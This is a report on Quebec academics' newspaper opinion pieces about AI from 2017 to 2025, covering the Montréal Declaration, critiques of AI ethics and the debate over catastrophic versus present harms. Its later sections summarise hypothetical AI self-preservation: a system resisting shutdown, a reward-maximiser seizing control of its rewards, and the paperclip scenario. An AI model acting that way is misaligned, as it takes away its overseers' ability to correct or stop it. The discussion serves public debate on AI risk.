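# Quebec academics' opinion pieces on AI in Le Devoir and La Presse, 2017 to 2025

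## The newspapers, the authors and the Montréal Declaration

Between 2017 and 2025, Quebec researchers, philosophers and jurists argued about artificial intelligence in the opinion pages of two French-language newspapers in Montreal, *Le Devoir* and *La Presse*. They disagreed over whether ethical principles can guide the technology, whether catastrophic risk or present harm deserves more attention, and what Quebec should put into law. Much of the argument is about the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a list of ten ethical principles that the Université de Montréal unveiled in December 2018. Two of the recurring authors, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, helped to draft it.

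### Two newspapers and their opinion pages

The politician and journalist Henri Bourassa founded *Le Devoir* in 1910. It is a small independent daily with a following among teachers, public servants and people in politics and the arts, and its editorial line has long favoured Quebec sovereignty. *La Presse* dates from 1884, has a much larger readership and has a federalist tradition. It stopped printing on weekdays at the start of 2016 and ended its Saturday print edition at the end of 2017, so nearly all of its opinion pieces in this debate appeared only in digital form.

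Le Devoir and La Presse publish texts by outside contributors alongside their own editorials and columns. Editors choose among the submissions without peer review and publish each text under its author's name, usually with the author's job title. A philosopher with a book-length argument has only a few paragraphs to present it, and readers may be persuaded partly by the job title.

*Le Devoir* also has a series for philosophers, "Le Devoir de philo", whose name plays on *devoir* as both duty and homework. The journalist Antoine Robitaille started it, according to PhiloTR, the online review of the philosophy department at the Cégep de Trois-Rivières. Contributors examine a question from the news using the ideas of one important thinker. Cégeps are the colleges between secondary school and university in Quebec, and the French-language ones require every student to take philosophy. This probably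 helps explain why a daily newspaper can find writers and readers for such a series.

This report is about pieces signed by Quebec academics that argue a position on AI in the opinion pages of Le Devoir or La Presse. News reports, interviews, staff editorials, journal articles and briefs to parliamentary committees are useful only as context.

Access to these opinion pieces today depends on the newspaper. BAnQ, Quebec's national library, holds full digitised issues of *Le Devoir* with searchable text, though the scanning sometimes splits a word in two, so a search for a name can miss a piece. Pieces in *La Presse* are harder to find, and a reader may have to start from the publication lists that authors keep themselves. This favours professors who keep their web pages up to date over people who wrote only once. Any selection made this way is partial, and the number of pieces on each side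 does not measure opinion among Quebec academics.

### Why Montreal had the argument early

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, had spent years on deep learning, a technique in which layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from large amounts of data. In October 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto used it to win the ImageNet image-recognition contest by about eleven percentage points. Technology companies then went looking for the few people who knew the method, many of whom worked alongside Bengio.

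Senneville-Robert (2021), in *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires*, a master's thesis on AI research in Montreal and Toronto, used press archives, institutional announcements and twelve interviews to trace how quickly public funding arrived. In September 2016 a federal research programme, Apogée, awarded 93.6 million Canadian dollars to IVADO, a Montreal institute that spreads AI techniques among researchers and businesses and had Bengio as one of its two scientific directors. The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy followed in March 2017, with an initial 125 million dollars for research chairs and for three institutes across the country. One of these was Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio had founded, which then changed from a research group inside the university into a non-profit organisation with much more independence. Scale AI, a consortium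 that grew out of a partnership between IVADO and the University of Waterloo, received a further 230 million federal dollars in February 2018, and the Quebec government eventually added 53 million.

Companies arrived over the same months. Google opened a Montreal laboratory in November 2016 under Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's. Microsoft bought the start-up Maluuba in January 2017 and turned it into a local research branch. Facebook hired Joëlle Pineau in September 2017 to run a laboratory in the city, and DeepMind, Google's sister company, hired Doina Precup in October to run another. Both were McGill University professors affiliated with Mila. Bengio had also co-founded a company, Element AI, in October 2016, and it raised 137.5 million dollars in June 2017.

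All but the Scale AI money came within about fourteen months. So Montrealers had concrete things to argue about: public funds, foreign laboratories and a small circle of professors who often held posts in both universities and industry.

### How the Declaration came about

Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design at the Université de Montréal, directed the consultation and described it in *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018). The consultation began with a forum at Montreal's convention centre on 2 and 3 November 2017, an initiative of the university and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funding body. At the close, the organisers presented a preliminary declaration built on seven values: autonomy, justice, well-being, privacy, democracy, knowledge and responsibility. A committee of nine had written it, including Bengio, Dilhac and Pineau, who by then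 was running Facebook's laboratory. They kept the text simple and consensual to leave the public room to interpret and complete it.

About fifteen workshops followed between February and October 2018, and more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups took part. Some sessions were citizens' cafés in public libraries, and others lasted a full day. The organisers gave each table a fictional scenario, such as driverless cars in a crowded street or a company restructuring its workforce. Participants first identified ethical problems that might exist by 2025, then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020 to address them, such as a certification scheme, a new mediator or a public policy. Other people answered an online questionnaire or sent in briefs.

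The list changed as a result. Justice became two principles, one on equity and one on diversity. Solidarity, prudence and environmental sustainability were added, and knowledge lost its separate heading. Participants ranked responsibility as the most pressing issue. The consultation had no power to make law, but participants at every table agreed on the need for legal provisions, training for everybody and independent bodies to oversee AI, whatever the sector.

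One AI professor who attended a workshop, and who had no tie to Mila or the company laboratories, told Senneville-Robert that the materials read like science fiction, while the trade in personal data was a current problem. He called the exercise a demagogic validation of something already in place. He is one anonymous witness to one workshop, and the new principles suggest that participants did change the text, but his complaint about the scenarios stands because the organisers chose them. Senneville-Robert himself thought that the promoters were sincere and that the Declaration also made Montreal more competitive as an AI centre.

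Dilhac and Abrassart reported that some participants and observers had attacked technicism, which the two professors described as an ideology that sees technology as the means to organise all of society rationally and reduces social questions to technical problems. Others had asked whether writing principles for AI might amount to endorsing that outlook. Dilhac and Abrassart granted that such distrust had historical grounds, but replied that criticism alone would neither stop innovation nor change its course.

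The university launched the finished text on 4 December 2018. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described it as a set of "ethical guidelines" and invited all citizens to sign.

### The ten principles and the recommendations

The principles have no order of rank, and the drafters themselves called them general and abstract. In plain words, they come to this:

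1. **Well-being.** AI should increase the well-being of all sentient beings.
2. **Autonomy.** It should give people more control over their lives, and nobody should use it to impose a way of living through surveillance or coercive incentives.
3. **Privacy and intimacy.** People need protection from intrusive AI and data collection, and must always be able to disconnect in their private lives.
4. **Solidarity.** AI must leave human bonds intact and should not replace people in tasks that call for a good human relationship.
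5. **Democratic participation.** People should get an understandable reason for a decision that affects them, and public authorities must be able to inspect the code.
6. **Equity.** AI should help to bring about a just society, without discrimination and with decent working conditions from the mine to the recycling plant.
7. **Inclusion of diversity.** It must not make society uniform or lock people into a profile drawn from their past behaviour.
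8. **Prudence.** Developers should anticipate harmful uses and restrict access to an algorithm when serious misuse is likely.
9. **Responsibility.** Only human beings can answer for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations, and only they may decide to kill.
10. **Sustainable development.** AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability.

The recommendations, which are more specific, appear in the full report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018). Dilhac, Abrassart and the project's scientific coordinator, Nathalie Voarino, drafted them mainly for Quebec and Canada. They wanted an independent body to monitor AI's effects and consult citizens, audits of high-risk systems before and after they reach the market, compulsory certification for systems in public organisations, and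 an online platform where people could report suspect systems. Other proposals concern digital literacy in schools and libraries, ethics training for engineers, tests for discrimination across different populations, and action against political disinformation. On international development, they asked that richer countries not exploit weak laws elsewhere to capture data and skilled people. In the chapter on the environment, they asked for an ecological and social label for AI systems.

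Several of these measures would need a statute or a regulator behind them. The Declaration supplies neither.

### What a signature commits anyone to

The Declaration is not legally binding. Any person, organisation or company that wishes to take part in responsible AI can sign it, and a signatory who ignores it faces no penalty under it. The project, which publishes under the name Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, presented the text as a guidance document, open to revision as the technology changes. The drafters added that ethical principles can be translated into political language and interpreted legally, but somebody else would have to do that, such as a legislature or a professional order rewriting its code of conduct.

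The declaration still gathered signatures. Senneville-Robert counted more than 1,900 citizens and 108 organisations by July 2020, and the project's own register, Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, lists 306 organisations, including the Université de Montréal's hospital centre and the Chambre des notaires du Québec, the professional order of notaries. The declaration has no legal force, but the AI professor in the thesis claimed to know of companies that had refused to sign on their lawyers' advice because the text gave them no legal basis for committing themselves. He named none, so his claim is hard to assess.

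Some of the drafters were still discussing how to put the Declaration into practice when they met on 1 February 2023, according to a report on how signatories handle the responsibility principle (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2024). Binding rules had to come from legislation, either Law 25 (Quebec's 2021 privacy reform) or AIDA (the federal AI bill that Parliament never adopted).

### The authors and their ties

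Days after the launch, the public learned which team the Quebec government had chosen for a new research network, OBVIA, the international observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology, based at Université Laval in Quebec City. A strategy paper commissioned by the province's economy ministry had recommended such a body in May 2018 and had presented expertise in responsible AI as an asset for the local industry. OBVIA's tasks (research, monitoring, public deliberation and policy advice) are almost the same as those the Declaration's drafters wanted for their independent body. It started with about 160 researchers. By November 2023 it had 240, from 19 colleges and universities, and 15 million dollars from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, according to Leduc's (2023) *L'irrésistible ascension* in the Quebec City newspaper *Le Soleil*. It had also helped the government prepare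 its 2021 strategy for AI in public administration. OBVIA is therefore only partly independent of the state, since it advises the government and is funded largely with public money.

Its director general at that time was Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations at Laval who had also sat on the Declaration's steering committee. Dilhac held a Canada Research Chair in public ethics and political theory at the Université de Montréal when he led the consultation. Bengio had the most ties, to Mila, IVADO, Element AI and the drafting committee. He warned of irresponsible and malicious uses of AI in 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California, and changed his mind in 2023 about how near the catastrophic risks might be. Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher who taught at Laval and then at McGill, chaired the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, which advises the Quebec government.

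The recurring critics are Marie-Claude Goulet, who challenged Bengio in print over the Declaration; Éric Martin, who teaches philosophy at cégep level; Jonathan Durand Folco of Saint Paul University in Ottawa; and Jonathan Martineau of Concordia University in Montreal. Durand Folco and Martineau wrote a book together on what they call algorithmic capital. None of the four sat on the committee that wrote the preliminary declaration.

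## Can ethical principles steer AI?

### A physician and a computer scientist

Three weeks after the forum that opened the consultation on the Declaration, Marie-Claude Goulet, a physician who taught at the Université de Montréal's faculty of medicine, asked in *Le Devoir* whether AI was progress at all. Her article, "Les menaces technicistes de l'intelligence artificielle" ("The technicist threats of artificial intelligence"), appeared on 25 November 2017 in *Perspectives*, the paper's weekend section. Because it ran in the "Devoir de philo" series, she argued through a thinker's ideas, choosing Miguel Benasayag, a Franco-Argentine philosopher and clinician who had written *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué ?* ("Augmented brain, diminished man?") the year before.

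She started with the public and corporate money that had reached Montreal's laboratories. Hardly anyone dared to question a promise with so much money behind it. She then drew on Benasayag, who observes that people feel more powerless, "like leaves in the storm", as their technology grows more powerful. He attributes this to people losing faith in the perfect future that history once seemed to promise, and says technology has replaced that faith without much thought from anybody.

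Benasayag refuses to side with either technophiles or technophobes, since the new world is already here. He wants a mixture of humans, nature, culture and technology in which technology serves life. Goulet thought the opposite had happened, citing the mobile phone. Benasayag argues that whatever technology makes possible tends to become an obligation. The phone made constant connection possible, and its owners now live with continuous work, a faster pace and a blurred line between private and public life.

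Benasayag criticizes technicism, the view of life that treats people as mechanisms and adapts them to technology. Behind the promise of an "augmented" human, he sees a crude physicalism that reduces human behaviour to a series of movements determined by the laws of physics and chemistry, and a person to a set of modules. He replies that a brain thinks only as part of a body with a history, rhythms and limits, and that things have meaning only for a creature with such a body. In his view, AI researchers are trying to program a brain without a body, and the resulting machine can accumulate unlimited information but cannot produce a world of meaning.

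Goulet also wrote that technology, though seen as neutral, has become a factory of values, chiefly yield, efficiency and productivity, which suit the multinationals that fund it. She added that the change is too quick for people to absorb as earlier generations absorbed language and writing.

Goulet ended with two examples about making coffee. In the first, Bengio, asked about future uses of AI, had described a house that knows its owner wants coffee at seven, reads out the emails and dims the lights in the evening. Goulet asked what the saved time would be for, and who could afford such a house while more than a third of humanity lacks enough food (she gave no source for that figure). In the second, a man of ninety complains to Benasayag that he needs more than half an hour every morning to make his coffee. He has to get round the furniture, reach for the filters on tiptoe, choose his favourite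 cup and say a word to his companion. Benasayag tells him not to despair, because that half-hour is what keeps him alive.

One patient's morning cannot show that help with small tasks harms people in general, and someone with bad arthritis may want the machine. The phone example is better, but it concerns phones rather than AI. Goulet examined no particular AI system and proposed no rule. Her *L'intelligence artificielle* (2018), a shorter version of the argument, appeared as a reading note in the journal *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme* and added heartbeats and sleep to the things that machines capture. Neither text mentions the Montréal Declaration.

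Bengio's reply, "La communauté de l'IA a bien fait ses devoirs" ("The AI community has done its homework"), ran a week later, on 2 December, as a "Libre opinion" in Le Devoir's *Perspectives* (2017). He mainly wanted to correct the impression that researchers design AI without regard to its social consequences, and he listed evidence against it. IVADO had recruited an ethicist, Martin Gibert. Mila worked with the philosopher Dominic Martin and two law professors, Catherine Régis and Vincent Gautrais. Bengio himself had contributed to the Asilomar principles, written to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau in support of a ban on killer robots, and stayed at a university in Montreal when he could have worked for a company in California. He was now helping to draft the Declaration with Dilhac and another philosopher, Christine Tappolet, and he hoped it would lead states to set rules.

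Bengio granted that AI makes abuses possible and that governments will have to share out the wealth it creates. He expected it to benefit medicine, education, the environment and access to justice, and robots to free people from repetitive work, which he called a form of modern slavery. He wrote that nobody could predict AI's effects exactly, any more than people could predict those of electricity or the personal computer. He was certain only that AI would take off with or without Montreal. He therefore thought it better to produce AI in Montreal, in an inclusive and humane way, so that the gains would be there to redistribute.

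### Which charge did Bengio answer?

Jean-Claude Ravet's *L'éthique et l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), an editorial in the Centre justice et foi's magazine *Relations*, argued that the reply showed how little the criticism interested Bengio. Ravet thought the Declaration was a sensible initiative, but he objected that Bengio and his colleagues saw only good and bad practices and wanted principles to tell them apart. If they stopped there, he argued, they would reassure the public without challenging the technicist ideology, to the satisfaction of what he called the techno-financial oligarchies of Silicon Valley and Wall Street.

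Ravet read Dilhac the same way. At the launch of the project, Dilhac had seemed to place the danger in the use of intelligent machines, not in the machines themselves. Ravet countered with the regrets of people who had built Facebook, among them Chamath Palihapitiya, who spoke of tools that destroy the social fabric. It is a good example, because a product can do that sort of damage while working as its makers intended. Ravet also saw a warning sign in the enthusiasm for the Declaration of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher he associated with transhumanism, but this is guilt by association. As a symbolic first step, Ravet wanted people to stop comparing AI with human intelligence, which in his view no computation can capture.

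Ravet was mostly right about Bengio's reply. Goulet reports in one sentence Benasayag's view that science and technology have developed without deep reflection on their human, ethical, social and environmental stakes, and Bengio answered that sentence fairly by citing ethicists and open letters. He also said something useful about who profits. But he never took up Benasayag's arguments about the body, possibilities that turn into obligations, or efficiency as a value in itself. Consulting ethicists does not address the last of these, since a laboratory can do so every week and still regard half an hour of making coffee as time to save. Bengio's one certainty is a reasonable point about competition, because one city that abstains will not stop the others, but it could also illustrate Goulet's claim that technological development imposes its own pace.

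The final Declaration came closer to Goulet's position than Bengio's letter had, because it included a right to disconnect and a principle of solidarity that the consultation had added. It is not known whether Goulet or Ravet had any part in this. Ethical principles could address some of Goulet's complaint, but they were less able to address her question about whether people want to live among ever more computers.

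### Principles before law

Bengio made a better case a year later in *The Montréal Declaration* (2018), an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He explained that the principles were meant to be the basis for new rules and laws, because existing laws did not always fit new situations.

Bengio took discrimination as one example. Police forces use AI to pick out districts at risk of crime. They send more officers there, the officers report more offences, and the new statistics strengthen the system's original bias. Researchers were developing algorithms to reduce discrimination, but governments would have to force businesses to use them. Another example was employment. Market forces decide which jobs disappear, and scientists can do little about that as scientists, so Bengio argued as a citizen for a stronger safety net with a kind of guaranteed income.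 He concluded that questions about the abuse of technology end up as political questions that should be decided collectively.

Bengio's position is stronger than the one Ravet attacked, because Bengio was not offering principles as a substitute for law. His reasoning seems to be that legislators cannot regulate a harm until people agree on how to name it, and that a public consultation can produce that agreement sooner than a parliament can produce a statute. A consultation is also open to people who would never appear before a parliamentary committee.

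Ethical principles have a second use that does not depend on legislators. Université de Montréal's *Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2023) presents the Declaration as a text for people who build AI or write its rules, but also for those who want to contest bad or careless directions and, if necessary, alert the public. An engineer whose employer has signed the Declaration could cite that commitment when challenging the employer. How much this helps depends on whether people outside the organization pay attention.

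Dilhac and Abrassart replied to the critics of technicism that criticism alone would not redirect innovation, which obliges those critics to say what would.

### Ethics as legitimation

Éric Martin (2021) argued in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* that the ethics of AI gives the public a reason to accept the technology but gives nobody real protection from it. He made this argument in a thirty-page academic journal article.

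Martin's first example was Jocelyn Maclure's opinion piece "Montréal peut être à l'avant-garde de la réflexion éthique sur l'intelligence artificielle", published in *Le Devoir* on 2 November 2017, the day the forum opened. By Martin's account, Maclure relied on researchers such as Bengio and Pineau to dismiss fears of a superintelligence as excessive. (Bengio took such fears much more seriously from 2023.) Maclure then discussed how to distribute AI's benefits fairly, as well as risks such as opaque systems, cyberattacks, loss of privacy and discriminatory algorithms. He wrote that, "fortunately", people in AI were generally sensitive to these questions. Martin objected that Maclure had taken the manufacturers' word on whether their product was dangerous, and had left himself only the details to discuss.

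To explain why philosophers would do this, Martin borrowed a classification from Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology. Feenberg sorts theories of technology by whether they treat it as neutral or as carrying values, and by whether they treat it as something humans can control. Martin placed the liberal ethicists among those who see technology as a neutral tool under human control. For Heidegger, technology carries values and escapes control, which leaves little to do except lament. Martin was closest to the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, which holds that technology carries the values of the society that makes it, and that a different society could make it differently. Goulet probably belongs there too, given Benasayag's hope for technology that serves life.

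Martin borrowed the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis's claim that ethics has replaced politics. Aristotle considered questions about how to live inseparable from questions about laws and institutions. Castoriadis thought that modern societies had lost confidence in large political projects and fallen back on ethics committees, which he compared to trying to live well in a badly built house. Martin thought that with AI, people are allowed to ask how to keep a robot from being sexist or racist, but not whether anyone needs the robot.

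Martin drew on the sociologist Michel Freitag's account of how culture, and later political institutions, used to set limits on technique. A medieval craftsman had some independence from tradition, but his guild still regulated the trade. Capitalism removed those limits and tied technique to profit. Computing has gone further, with systems that collect data on what people do and manage their conduct in real time. Efficiency has become the purpose of technique, so nobody debates what the purpose should be. AI now takes over part of human judgement. Martin therefore found something contradictory in the phrase "ethical AI", because AI's makers add values at the end to a technology that relieves people of the duty to judge.

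He also looked at who worked with whom. Dilhac had become an associate member of Mila, directed OBVIA's work on public deliberation and sat with Bengio on the federal government's advisory council on AI. The Université de Montréal announced that the two had worked "hand in hand". Martin added that university organisations had paid heavily for special sections in *Le Devoir* that amounted to propaganda for AI, but he gave no figures. One text by Bengio may come from such a section. Mila lists his "Vers une plaque tournante de l'IA à Montréal" ("Towards an AI hub in Montreal"), of 22 September 2018, with five other articles from that day's paper, on subjects from economic development to the citizens' consultation. The grouping suggests a special section more than the opinion pages, but the list does not confirm this or show that anyone paid.

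Parts of Martin's case are weaker than they look. Following the business columnist Olivier Schmouker, he pointed out that companies were already breaching the principles when the Declaration came out. They were monitoring people through facial recognition and connected home assistants, and the oil company Suncor planned to replace about five hundred truck drivers with driverless trucks. But people also break laws, and this is usually taken as a reason to enforce them. A more serious problem is that Martin's theory can explain away any counterexample. If the system produces its own approved critics, stricter principles only give it better cover. He even counted the campaign against killer robots as part of a false debate because the campaigners don't address capitalism, although Bengio was asking governments as part of that campaign to ban a technology outright.

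His point about ownership and purpose is harder to answer, because a company that signs the Declaration keeps the same owners, data and reasons for building its products. But Martin's remedy is a different form of society, which is little help to a hospital that has to decide next year whether to buy a diagnostic system. The critique has since been developed in books. In 2023, Écosociété published *Bienvenue dans la machine*, by Martin and Sébastien Mussi, another college philosophy teacher, and *Le capital algorithmique*, by Durand Folco and Martineau, according to the biographical notes to a journal text by Martin, Mussi and colleagues.

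Nadia Seraiocco's *Résistances et contrepoids face à l'IA* (2020) made a more practical version of the objection. She agreed that principles carry little weight against the economic powers that profit from AI, and concluded that public funders should make following them a condition of every grant. This would have had real force in Quebec, where governments had paid for so much of the research. Her proposal accepts the principles as they stand and changes only the consequences of ignoring them. In the same issue, Relations headed extracts from a paper by IRIS, a Montreal research institute, with the question of whether the whole ethical debate was a "show de boucane", a smoke show.

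### COVI, a test with a real product

Evidence that the Declaration changed anyone's conduct would be, for example, a signatory withdrawing a system or refusing a contract. The number of signatures doesn't show this, and some of the drafters were still working out how to apply the text in 2023. The pandemic provides a better test because it led several of the same people to work on an actual product.

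In the spring of 2020, Bengio and a team at Mila were developing COVI, a contact-tracing phone app meant to slow the spread of COVID-19. A group of Quebec ethicists supported them. In his footnotes, Martin named Tappolet, Gibert, Maclure and Daniel Weinstock, a professor of law at McGill. Bengio had cited Tappolet and Gibert, among others, against Goulet in 2017.

Weinstock said he had been doubtful at first, mainly about privacy, but the team had impressed him by putting privacy and voluntary use ahead of accuracy. Maclure told *La Presse* in April that fear of abuse should not stop people from acting. He argued that with clear rules and the safeguards of the rule of law, the problem became one of governance rather than technology. Ravet had criticised nearly the same position two years earlier.

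In "Entre le technosolutionnisme et le catastrophisme", an opinion piece published in *La Presse* on 19 May, Maclure was less optimistic about Mila and the political philosophy behind its choices, according to Martin. On 27 May, the same newspaper published "Les loups dans la bergerie de l'intelligence artificielle 'éthique'" ("The wolves in the fold of 'ethical' artificial intelligence") by Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science. Gingras objected that Mila saw itself as "above Quebec's public institutions". Bengio defended the application on Radio-Canada on 19 May, according to the press list on his website, and *Le Devoir* described it as "intelligent and ethical" in a headline on 23 May.

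The federal government did not adopt COVI. Martin, citing Radio-Canada, attributed the refusal to the data the team wanted, which included people's locations and a good deal of health and demographic information.

If that account is right, the ethicists had some influence on the design but too little on the amount of data. Martin's theory also holds only in part. Maclure helped the laboratory, then criticised it in a newspaper less than six weeks after his April interview, which would be surprising if an ethicist's function were to approve. His article could not stop the application, but Ottawa could, because Mila needed the government to adopt it. A company that sells its system directly to customers needs no such permission.

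## Catastrophic risk or present harm?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many of the first worries in Quebec were about classrooms. Houle (2023) reported in *« ChatGPT, qu’es-tu? »*, a research note for Quebec's National Assembly, that Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf in Montreal had blocked the chatbot on its network and that some teachers thought it could put an end to remote exams. Durand Folco published "Ceci n'est pas un professeur d'université" ("This is not a university professor") in *Le Devoir* in 2022, a text included in a reading list on AI from UQO, a university in Gatineau. By spring 2023, people were also arguing about whether AI might endanger humanity.

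### The pause letter

On 29 March 2023, Mila announced that Bengio had joined several hundred people in signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted to use the time to develop protocols to make such systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. They described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023).

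The request would have let laboratories go on studying and using everything up to the level of GPT-4, but University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), a profile of Bengio, described it as a call for "a complete halt to research". Bengio told the magazine that companies had carried on as before, though he thought opinion had shifted radically among the public, decision-makers and researchers.

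Yoshua Bengio wrote on his website that he would probably not have signed an open letter on giant AI systems a year earlier. An "unexpected acceleration" changed his mind, according to Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of ‘risk of extinction’ from AI* that in May Bengio signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has since joined more than 1,500 people in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outdoes human beings), according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

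In 2017 and 2018 Bengio had written about biased policing, lost jobs and killer robots, all cases in which people use AI badly or fail to share its gains. Maclure could then cite him as an authority against the fear of superintelligence. In his reply to Goulet, Bengio had treated competition as a reason to build AI in Montreal, but by 2023 he saw it as part of the danger. He still wanted governments to make binding rules and share out the benefits, so he had kept his earlier fears while adding a new one.

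### Bengio's argument

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the American *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) warned that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years. He explained his reasoning step by step after a panel he had initiated at Mila on 14 August 2023. In *Dialogues interdisciplinaires*, Bengio, Lequesne and colleagues (2024) answered seven questions in writing for OBVIA, IVADO and Mila. These answers are not newspaper opinion pieces, but they are useful here because Bengio and Maclure responded to some of the same questions.

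Bengio began his argument with AI's growing capabilities. He wrote that researchers used to expect human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but that he and other prominent scientists now thought it could arrive within two decades, perhaps within a few years. Because digital computers differ from brains, he expected machines at that level to have considerable intellectual advantages over people.

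He then argues that nobody knows how to make sure such a system does what its designers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Bengio wrote that no advanced system at the time was clearly safe from it.

Some people will use capable systems to do harm on purpose. His examples are disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons. A company or government with a large lead in AI might also use it to take excessive power, first economic, then political and finally military.

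An AI could also escape human control. In the simplest scenario, people give a powerful system the goal of preserving itself, as some already say they want to do, and it then has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In his interview with University Affairs, Bengio explained how this could happen even if nobody gave the system that goal. A system that maximises rewards does best by taking control of whatever supplies them, like a trained grizzly bear clever enough to leave its cage and take the fish.

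Competition makes these risks worse. Companies try to dominate their markets, and very few can afford the computing and specialised staff needed for the most advanced AI. States may start an arms race, in which a mistake could lead to loss of control. Bengio concluded that governments should act before a crisis. They could act on who has access to powerful AI, how well it follows human intentions, how capable it is and how much it can do in the world.

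The argument about loss of control requires many more assumptions than the argument about misuse, which requires only a capable system and someone with bad intentions. Bengio himself wrote that uncertainty grows from misuse to concentrated power to loss of control. The possible damage grows in the same order. He is therefore mostly arguing for precautions against an irreversible outcome, and his case depends on how likely that outcome must be to justify them. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) again named the same three dangers: destructive acts by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control.

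### The case for putting present harms first

Maclure wrote an opinion piece called "ChatGPT, baratineur" ("ChatGPT, smooth talker"). McGill University's *Textes d'opinion, entrevues et articles*, a list of his public writing and interviews, gives no outlet or date for it. The title sounds like a complaint about fluent talk that may not be true, but the title alone doesn't establish his argument. Two longer texts make his position clearer.

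The earlier one is a journal article, *Le nouvel âge de l’intelligence artificielle*, which Maclure wrote with Marie-Noëlle Saint-Pierre, an ethics adviser at the commission he chaired. Maclure and Saint-Pierre (2018) argued that people tended to see AI with either excessive enthusiasm or catastrophism, and that both made it hard to identify the real ethical problems: responsibility for a machine's decisions, discrimination, systems whose reasoning nobody can interpret, privacy and the automation of work.

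Maclure and Saint-Pierre took Nick Bostrom as the main proponent of the catastrophic view. In his best-known thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys humanity because people might switch it off and their atoms could be made into more paperclips. Maclure and Saint-Pierre replied that a scenario is not probable just because it is conceivable. Machine learning finds correlations in large datasets, and they could not see how it would produce autonomous agents concerned for their own survival. They also saw no reason to think that general intelligence could exist apart from a body, emotions, desires and social relations. They admitted that a full demonstration would take more space than they had.

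Maclure held to this view after ChatGPT's release. In the 2023 dialogue, he called the risks of existing systems major and wanted binding rules urgently, but he did not think it imminent, or even plausible, that a superintelligence would escape human control. He had sat on the Montréal Declaration's scientific committee, according to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Jocelyn Maclure*, so he and Bengio both supported the Declaration despite their disagreement.

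Sonja Solomun, a doctoral student in communication at McGill and deputy director of its Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, was most concerned about power. A handful of companies make decisions about AI that affect billions of people, and systems trained on data from an unequal society reproduce its inequalities. She wanted outright bans in some cases, for example where people must accept surveillance to get housing or education. Bengio had also listed the concentration of power among his three dangers, so their views are closer than the labels "catastrophic" and "present" suggest.

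### Could AI escape control, and how soon?

According to the dialogue's conclusion, the disagreement over loss of control stems partly from different ideas of intelligence. Maclure argued that animal intelligence arose as living organisms adapted and reproduced over a long evolution, that some of its properties may be impossible in inorganic matter, and that even an AI with a robot body might lack them. Bengio, answering the same question, said that intelligence takes many forms and that a future AI might judge the morality of actions very differently from people. Nothing in neuroscience or AI research led him to think human intelligence was the highest possible. But he expected some upper limit, because many problems can't be solved with limited computing power, so he doubted the idea of a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence.

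Maclure's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI will ever be much like a person. It is weaker against Bengio's argument, which requires only a system that pursues a goal competently and treats people as obstacles. But a system that is good at many tasks may still be unable to overcome a society that defends itself, and the story of the grizzly bear doesn't show whether it could.

On timing, Maclure and Saint-Pierre had relied partly on what AI could not do in 2018, such as recognise cause and effect, though they added the qualifier "for now". Such limits were a poor guide to the future. Houle noted in April 2023 that GPT-4 had scored among the top 10 per cent in a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had been among the bottom 10 per cent. *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT*, a report by OBVIA members (Marchildon, Boine and colleagues, 2024), described how larger models acquire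 abilities that their developers had not predicted. This supports Bengio's point about poor understanding, though gaining an unpredicted ability, such as algebra, is different from developing harmful aims. His longer estimate of two decades runs until 2043, so nobody can yet say whether it was right.

### Does one danger take attention from the other?

Caroline Lequesne, a law professor at the Université Côte d'Azur in France, made this objection most clearly on the Mila panel. She accepted that governments should anticipate the worst scenarios, which she called possible and even probable, but warned against "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future". She said manipulated opinion and pornographic deepfakes were already hurting people, especially the most vulnerable. Neglecting these harms, she argued, would also lead companies and public bodies to think they could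 do as they liked.

Bengio partly answers this by asking for laws that cover all current and anticipated harms, with closer scrutiny for the graver ones. A regulator with a fixed budget would still have to decide where to send its inspectors. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* treats extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely, but allows that discussing it could draw policymakers to AI safety in general, though such an emotive issue might also backfire.

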